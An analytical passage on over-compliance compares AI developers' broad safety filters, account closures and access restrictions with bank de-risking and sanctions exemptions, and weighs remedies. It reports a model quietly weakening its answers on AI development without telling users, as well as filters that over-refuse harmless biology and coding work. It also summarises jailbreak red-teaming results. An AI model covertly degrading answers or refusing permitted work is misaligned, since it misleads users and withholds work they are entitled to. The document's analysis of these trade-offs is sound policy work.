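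Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent in testing. In September, Anthropic promised users of its programming tool about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters (*Made with Fable 5.1*). It also let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, but not write code to exploit them. Both percentages are relative reductions, so they don't show how many harmless requests Anthropic still blocks.

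Professional biologists gained less from the August update. Fable still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus, and Anthropic said Fable wasn't yet usable for drug development.

How much scientists lose without Mythos depends on how well Opus does the same work and whether its safeguards allow it. In Anthropic's November tests of protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 percent with its safeguards off. A scientist approved to use Opus without safeguards would lose very little by not having Mythos. A scientist without approval also has to deal with Opus's filters, and older Opus models were the strictest models tested by Wintermute and colleagues.

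Users can't judge a loss they don't know about. Fable 5 originally limited its help with developing advanced AI models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. It later decided to make the limits visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff." An AI researcher who had received a deliberately weakened answer might have blamed the model, or abandoned a good idea because the answer made it look bad.

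### What account appeals can and can't measure

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it closes and how many of those closures it reverses. The table covers three half-years and draws on Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The figures for late 2025 are Anthropic's, as repeated by the campaign site No AI Lockout.

| Period | Accounts closed | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
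|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Closures rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and the success rate tripled. Anthropic may have become less careful about which accounts it closed, or more willing to admit mistakes. The totals also include accounts closed for fraud or abuse, so they don't show how many people lost access because of the country rules.

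If Anthropic was right to reverse those 42,000 decisions, it wrongly closed at least 42,000 accounts in six months. The true number is probably higher, because users appealed only about 3.5 percent of closures. If the unappealed closures were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and anyone running thousands of fake accounts is unlikely to appeal each closure. The true number could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

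Many people with a good case won't appeal. According to Anthropic's help page, they have to log in to the closed account to reach the form. Someone with a free account may find it easier to sign up with a rival, which takes a few minutes. That person probably loses very little, but the wrongful refusal still goes uncounted.

The appeal figures also leave out most of the refusals that matter here. A biologist whose question gets blocked still has an account, so there is nothing to appeal. Anthropic asks people to report wrongly blocked requests through a feedback button instead. Someone whom geoblocking stops from signing up has no account, and so can't appeal the loss of one. An employee whose company has switched off Claude would have to complain to the company.

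### Banks look for other suppliers

A restriction can keep costing money after it ends, because customers prepare for the next one. *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* reports that the June 2026 restrictions pushed foreign banks to diversify their AI suppliers, because they feared suddenly losing advanced models again. Some European regulators had also reportedly raised concerns in private about banks depending on too few suppliers.

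A bank can keep a second supplier ready as insurance against losing its main model. Suppose this costs $2 million a year, and the bank would lose $20 million if it went without its main model for three months while arranging a replacement. The second supplier is worth paying for if the bank thinks the chance of that happening is more than 10 percent a year. The bank pays the $2 million even in years when nobody cuts it off. The banks were worried about rising costs as well as about the US government, and a second supplier also helps during technical failures and price negotiations, so only part of the $2 million is a cost of access controls.

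The report gives no figures for how much work the banks moved or which suppliers they moved it to. A European bank that adds Gemini to Claude still depends on American companies. To protect itself from another American order, it would need a European or Chinese supplier, or an open-weight model on its own computers.

DeepSeek's large market shares in countries such as Belarus and Cuba don't show whether the June 2026 order caused a shift to Chinese models, because the figures cover use before the order. The Chinese medical-device company opened its DeepSeek assistant more than a year before the order, too. To measure a shift, researchers would need to follow the same customers before and after the order and find out why they switched.

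If customers switch suppliers, their loss may shrink over time. Once a bank has paid for the switch, it loses only the difference in quality, which could disappear if the new supplier improves. The American developer loses revenue, but no beneficial use of AI is lost if the bank gets the same work done.

### Who loses most?

Large companies probably lose the most beneficial use in total because they use AI the most, but small ones can lose more per employee. If checking a new supplier's security and contract costs $20,000, that is $1,000 per employee at a firm of 20 and $2 at a firm of 10,000. Humlum and Vestergaard found that larger Danish firms were no more likely to encourage chatbot use but were more likely to buy a company version. A small firm whose staff use ordinary subscriptions may also have nobody at the developer to call when something goes wrong.

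People in poorer countries often have fewer substitutes, and measuring their loss in dollars greatly understates it. Three lost hours are worth $150 at the accounting office, but only $6 to someone who earns $2 an hour. Restricting access to approved users can widen the gap between rich and poor countries. In September 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters for approved users, only to certain American organisations, though it said it was working with the US government to include others. A virologist in Lagos would have had to use Opus for questions that an approved laboratory in Boston could ask Mythos.

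Foreign employees could lose access while their colleagues keep it. Suppose another order like the one of June 2026 bars three engineers in a team of ten. Their employer could switch off the model for only those three, which would put them at a disadvantage at work. Or it could switch off the model for all ten because they share the same code, including the seven who are allowed to use it. We can only guess which option employers would choose, because the June order ended before many of them had to decide.

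### How much safety do the refusals buy?

A wide safety margin can be worth the beneficial use it blocks if it prevents a disaster. Anthropic found in its assessments that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a biological weapon help that they couldn't get anywhere else. The filters also did well in tests before the launch. One outside tester found that Fable 5 answered none of its harmful hacking requests, even when the tester used 30 publicly known tricks for getting past safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of attempts, people whom Anthropic had invited to break the filters found no trick that worked on everything, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one.

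Blocking a question achieves much less if another model will answer it. In tests by Marshall and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95 percent of the 398 risky biology questions, while the strictest Claude models refused about 95 percent. But the researchers recorded only whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct or useful. A strict filter on the best model still blocks help that only that model can give.

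A model can refuse more dangerous requests without refusing more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46 percent of the risky questions to 74 percent, and it still answered almost all the harmless ones. If Anthropic is right that the narrower filter in its August update still catches the dangerous requests, the update also suggests that much of Fable's original margin was unnecessary.

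Anthropic could reply that it didn't have the better filter in June, and that waiting for one would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months. The broad filter denied biologists a useful tool that an ideal filter would have let them use. But programmers and accountants got the tool sooner than they would have with a delay, and biologists had to wait only those weeks or months.

Whether a wide margin is worthwhile depends mostly on how much it lowers the chance of a disaster, which nobody has measured. Suppose the margin blocks useful work worth $100 million a year, and the disaster it might prevent would cost $100 billion. The margin is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points a year. Better records of wrongly blocked requests would improve the estimate of lost work, but the change in the chance of disaster would still be a guess, and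 two careful people could easily disagree about it by a factor of 100.

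## Can rules be written so that companies do not over-comply?

Better rules can reduce over-compliance, but only if they change what a company expects to gain or lose by serving someone. US officials spent almost twenty years telling banks not to drop whole classes of customer, with little visible effect. Legal permissions have worked somewhat better, although banks still delay or refuse payments that the law allows. Since 2025, US regulators have threatened to penalise banks for some refusals, but it is too early to know whether these threats work.

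The $20,000 client from the earlier example shows how these remedies differ. The company refuses this client because it would expect to lose $5,000 by screening and serving the client.

| Remedy | Screen and serve | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$5,000 | $0 | Refuse |
| Officials say they dislike refusals | −$5,000 | $0 | Refuse |
| No penalty for a company that did the $15,000 check | +$5,000 | $0 | Serve |
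| A shared check cuts the screening cost to $5,000 | +$5,000 | $0 | Serve |
| Refusing a lawful client costs $10,000 on average | −$5,000 | −$10,000 | Serve |

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish a company that has taken specified steps. It protects the company but doesn't reduce the risk the client poses. If a violation would do $50 million of harm and a screened client has a 1 in 5,000 chance of committing one, serving that client still causes $10,000 of expected harm, which the public now bears. Charging companies for wrongful refusals instead would make them serve such clients at a loss, so they may raise their prices or leave that market.

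### Reassuring the banks

In April 2005, FinCEN (2005) and the bank regulators issued guidance on serving money-transfer firms. They said banks would "not be held responsible for their customers' compliance" with money-laundering law. In 2014, FinCEN added that a bank didn't need to know a transfer firm's individual customers, and that it opposed closing these firms' accounts wholesale.

Some bankers told GAO in 2021 that examiners still expected them to check those individual customers. GAO heard from only six banks on this subject, too few to show how common the problem was. But the complaint helps explain why banks might ignore a reassuring statement. FinCEN administers the law, while examiners from other agencies inspect the banks. According to Just Security's *Treasury is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-risking*, these examiners face consequences when a bank helps criminals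 but none when it turns customers away. Their incentives are much like those of a bank's own compliance officer.

Regulators tried to address this between 2018 and 2021. They announced that isolated or technical violations would generally not lead to enforcement action, which could reduce the penalty a bank expected if the bank believed the announcement. They also revised the examiners' manual and ran training courses. At the end of 2021, associations of banks, charities and transfer firms told GAO that they couldn't yet tell whether these changes had improved access.

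The Treasury published its De-Risking Strategy in April 2023, as Congress required. Rosenberg (2023) said in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking* that the strategy identified profitability as the main reason for de-risking, but that the cost of compliance affects profitability. The strategy's proposals included more consistent examinations, better training for examiners and new technology for checking identities.

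Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* concludes that the strategy offered nothing new and played down the government's own role. The law firm notes that even the Treasury didn't expect any one of its proposals to be transformative. Just Security was more hopeful, partly because the Treasury had finally accepted that examiners contribute to de-risking.

The Treasury considered combining the payments of several small foreign banks into one larger account, which could change a correspondent bank's decision to refuse them. Suppose ten banks each bring the correspondent $20,000 in profit before checks and expected penalties, which cost $25,000 per bank. The correspondent would refuse all ten, but it would accept a single combined account that brought in $200,000 and cost $150,000. The payments would be no safer, so this works only if one large account is cheaper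 to check than ten small ones.

There is no good measure of what the strategy achieved. Two years later, the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Overcoming derisking of humanitarian payment channels to regions impacted by sanctions* (2025) called bank de-risking an increasingly prominent problem for aid groups. That is an aid group's judgement rather than a count, and new sanctions may have made the problem worse. *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* argues convincingly that reassurance has achieved so little because regulators kept imposing huge fines while asking banks to be less cautious.

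### Permission in writing

In December 2022, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in UN sanctions. An asset freeze normally forbids giving money to a listed person or group, even indirectly. Aid groups in places such as Yemen and north-west Syria can't avoid paying some taxes to listed authorities, and the exemption lets them do so. The United States soon issued a similar permission covering many of its own sanctions programmes.

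The early evidence was encouraging but thin. The Global Observatory's *One Year On* (2023) reports that banks investigated one organisation's payments less often in the months after the resolution, but warns that the exemption may not be the only reason for such changes. The International Peace Institute's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* (2024) found that the exemption had made it easier for aid groups to use banks, and that nobody had reported aid reaching listed people because of it. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, since aid groups have little reason to look for evidence against an exemption they need.

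The Security Council first applied the exemption to its al-Qaida and ISIL sanctions for only two years, then extended it in December 2024. Jaeger's *Strengthening national tri-sector groups* found that even after the extension, transfers were frequently delayed, often by several months, and some failed entirely.

The decision rule would predict this. The exemption reduces the chance of a sanctions penalty, but the bank must still pay to check that the payment qualifies, and it must still follow money-laundering rules. The payment may also pass through several banks, any of which can stop it. If it must pass through four banks, and each lets through 90 percent of the exempt payments it receives, only about 66 percent of such payments arrive.

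Technology companies received a similar permission for Iran. In September 2022, during mass protests there, the US Treasury widened a standing licence for internet communication services. The new version, General License D-2, covered more social media, video-calling and cloud services. It also dropped the condition that communications be "personal", which companies could hardly check without reading users' messages.

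Dropping that condition should have helped more than reassurance would, because it reduced both the cost of screening and the chance of a violation. But there is no reliable count of the companies that returned to Iran because of the new licence. Permission can bring a company back. GitHub, which had restricted Iranian developers' accounts in 2019, obtained its own licence and restored full service in January 2021. That licence named GitHub, so the company's lawyers didn't have to decide whether a general permission covered it. GitHub also wanted to return, since it had applied for the licence.

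Many companies have little desire to return. Like the websites that blocked Cubans from free services, they may earn too little from these users to bother working out what a licence allows.

### Promising not to punish

The Treasury studied whether extra help from regulators would persuade banks to serve firms that send money to Somalia. The firms were willing to accept stricter checks in return. GAO reports that the banks were generally unwilling to take part without a guaranteed safe harbour, and that some would have refused even with one.

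A safe harbour covers only the penalties of the government that grants it. Banks that still refused to serve firms sending money to Somalia said that the transfers were inherently too risky. Smaller banks also feared that their correspondent banks would drop them for serving these firms. A small bank could then lose its access to foreign payments, even if US regulators had promised not to fine it.

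The US and Swiss governments tried something close to a safe harbour in 2020, for sales of food and medicine to Iran. Foreign governments and banks could get written confirmation from the Treasury that US sanctions wouldn't affect an approved payment channel. In return, they had to check the transactions carefully and give the Treasury detailed information. Just Security calls the arrangement "ill-fated" but still recommends more letters of this kind. Heavy reporting duties can cancel out the benefit of a safe harbour. The company in the example would still refuse the $20,000 client if the safe harbour required a $25,000 check.

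GAO also asked about paying banks to accept risky customers, for instance through tax credits. Some bankers and regulators warned that this would attract banks with weak controls. These banks might then break the rules and pay large fines, and the whole industry could become cautious again.

### Penalising refusals

In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans", directing regulators to stop banks from refusing customers because of their political or religious beliefs or lawful business activities. The next month, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest US banks, said such refusals could count against a bank's community-lending rating and its applications to open branches or merge, according to Woods Rogers' *“Fair Banking” Executive Order Directs Federal Regulators to Address Debanking* (2025).

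This could be a strong incentive for a bank that wants to merge. If the merger is worth $1 billion to the bank, a refusal that lowers the chance of approval by just 0.001 percentage points costs it $10,000 on average. The incentive is much weaker for a bank with no plans to merge or expand.

Regulators have also restricted themselves. In April 2026, the OCC and another bank regulator, the FDIC, stopped using "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will embarrass a bank, as a separate basis for supervision. Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) explains that supervision had been inconsistent because the agencies had never managed to define which customers posed this risk. According to the OCC (2026), the rule also forbids the agencies from pushing banks to close accounts because of a customer's beliefs. The rule removes one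 vague reason for punishing a bank but leaves the money-laundering penalties in place.

In October 2026, the OCC reported that between 2020 and September 2025, all nine of the largest national banks had policies that may have led them to deny or limit services because of customers' beliefs or lawful business (*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies*, 2026). The head of the OCC called this "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination, but the policies are weaker evidence than that because they don't show how many customers the banks refused or why. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since begun to act against the nine banks, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026).

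The OCC's review ended a month after the order, so it can't show whether the order worked. It also covered a different problem from most over-compliance. Some of the banks' policies restricted oil exploration, coal and firearms. No money-laundering rule tells banks to avoid those industries, so the banks may have been protecting their image or following their own values. A bank can still refuse a Somali transfer firm, however, by citing the risk of money laundering.

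The order may make banks more careful about how they refuse customers. Alvarez & Marsal's *Navigating the US Policy Landscape on De-Risking and Debanking* advises them to record a specific reason for each refusal, and warns that closing accounts automatically after three suspicion reports may no longer survive scrutiny. This would help customers like those on the Mexican border if banks really looked at each case, but a bank might just write a better explanation for a decision it had already made.

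Vague penalties for refusing customers can also lead companies to serve customers they should refuse. A bank might keep a suspicious customer because the customer is politically active and could complain of discrimination. The bank faces one penalty for refusing and another for serving, and it may not know which is larger.

### Clearer limits and more time for AI companies

The US government could replace private letters to AI developers with published limits, for instance on how well a model can find software flaws. This would reduce the caution that comes from not knowing what the government will object to next.

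A published limit wouldn't have kept Fable 5 available to Americans in June 2026, because Anthropic's main difficulty that night was not knowing who its users were. A good limit also takes time to write. The 2025 framework used training computation, which is easy to measure but is a poor measure of what a model can do. A limit based on abilities would be more relevant, but developers and officials could disagree about the test results.

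The government may also need to act faster than it can write a rule. It could reserve private letters for emergencies and let each one expire after, say, 30 days unless the government publishes its reasons and criteria. Companies would still obey the letter, but they would have less reason to stay cautious after it expired.

Giving companies more time to comply is the most direct remedy for forced over-inclusion. Anthropic had less than five hours to obey the June order, whereas the chip rule of November 2026 gave existing data centres 90 days. A developer with 90 days could check its users' identities and cut off only those the order covered, but forbidden users would keep their access in the meantime. That may be acceptable if the government wants to slow a rival country's industry over several years, but not if a new jailbreak could immediately help someone attack a hospital.

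A shorter delay can still be useful if it comes with a safe harbour. The government could order a developer to block all apparent foreigners within a day and check everyone else within a month, and promise not to punish the developer for mistakes made during that month. Some foreigners, such as a French student in Boston, might keep their access for a few weeks, but millions of Americans would not be cut off while the developer checked them.

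### Proof, lists and appeals

Reusable proof of eligibility would make screening cheaper. A user would prove her citizenship or residence once, to an organisation that the government and developers trust, and get a digital credential that she could show to any developer. Suppose an identity check costs $5 and a free user is worth $2 a year to a developer. The developer would rather refuse that user than pay for the check, but it would serve her if accepting an existing credential cost only 10 cents.

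GAO asked bankers about a similar idea, shared databases of customer information that would save each bank from collecting the same documents. All of them said that regulators would have to support the database in some way. Without that support, each bank would still have to repeat the checks to satisfy its examiners. Treasury staff told GAO that regulators would find it difficult to vouch for any such database. A credential for AI users would have the same problem unless the government said that developers could rely on it.

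The bankers also pointed out that a database wouldn't show them what happened to money after it reached a high-risk country. Similarly, a credential for AI users would help most with rules about who the customer is, and much less with resale or misuse.

The risk to privacy is a serious drawback, because an organisation that issues credentials could end up with a record of who uses which powerful AI models. A better design would confirm only that the holder is eligible, without telling the issuer where the credential was used. People without suitable documents would still have no access, and a stolen credential might work with every developer at once.

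Lists of approved users, like the one for Mythos 5, are even simpler. If a customer is on the government's list, the developer can serve it with almost no screening and little risk of a penalty. But customers who are not on it start to look suspicious. Two nonprofit representatives warned GAO that a shared database could turn into a list of approved organisations and put smaller groups at a disadvantage.

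The same could happen with AI. A large bank has lawyers who can apply for a place on the list, and it may already know the officials who decide. A start-up might not hear about the list until its competitors are on it. Publishing the criteria and giving every applicant an answer within a fixed time would reduce the large firm's advantage, though officials would need enough staff to meet the deadline.

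Expensive identity checks also favour large developers. If a verification system costs $5 million to build, a developer with 100 million users pays 5 cents per user, while one with 10,000 users pays $500. The small developer would probably do better to stop serving everyone the rule might cover. A shared credential system could remove most of this disadvantage, unless the largest developers owned it and charged their competitors to use it.

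Notice and appeal would help people whom a company has refused by mistake. Charities and money-transfer firms have long complained that banks close their accounts with little warning and no explanation, and the Treasury offered in 2023 to study the problem. If an AI developer had to tell someone why it refused her, for example because of her country or her employer's ownership, she could correct a mistake or find another supplier.

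Appeals affect a company's decisions only if it pays a penalty when it loses. In the example of the $20,000 client, the company starts serving when a wrongful refusal costs it more than $5,000 on average. If only one wrongly refused client in a hundred appeals and wins, the penalty for each lost appeal would have to exceed $500,000. An automatic explanation and an easy appeal would raise the number who win, so a much smaller penalty would be enough. But penalising refusals makes no sense when a company cannot identify its users in time, because it would then face a penalty whether it served everyone or no one.

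Advance notice also creates a security risk, because a forbidden user who gets a week's warning can use that week to copy as many answers as possible. The developer could suspend a suspicious account immediately, explain why, and quickly review the decision if the user objects.

### The case for leaving the line unclear

A government may not want companies to know exactly what a rule allows. When banks must report cash transactions above a fixed amount, some customers split a large payment into smaller ones to stay below it. A Chinese company could do the same under the chip rule, which sets an exact threshold, by renting from several operators and staying below the threshold with each. If the government kept the threshold secret, the company couldn't be sure that any amount was safe.

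Officials also worry that each exception will become a loophole. Just Security reports that this fear made the Treasury reluctant to help people who had lost access to their banks, even though officials sympathised with them. As another reason for caution, Treasury staff told GAO that if the US government made it easier to send money to countries with weak controls, those countries would have less reason to improve them.

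These arguments are good when a single violation could do enormous harm and lawful users have close substitutes. It may then be reasonable to turn away 1,000 harmless people to stop one dangerous person. They are weaker if the dangerous person can download an open-weight model instead, or if the harmless people include biologists who need the best model for their work.

Ambiguity can also hinder lawful customers more than evaders. An ordinary customer may give up after one refusal, while a determined evader will try other companies until one accepts him. A vague rule can also lead a large developer to refuse lawful users, while a small reseller that doesn't expect to get caught ignores the rule.

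The government can avoid some of this by telling companies clearly what their duties are without telling users how companies detect evasion. It could publish who is eligible and which checks protect a developer from punishment, and let the developer keep secret how it spots false documents or shared accounts. It could also forbid arrangements whose purpose is to get around a threshold, as long as it protected companies that had no reason to suspect one. An evader who knows that a developer checks passports still needs a convincing passport, but if he knew which payment patterns made the developer suspicious, he could pay another way.
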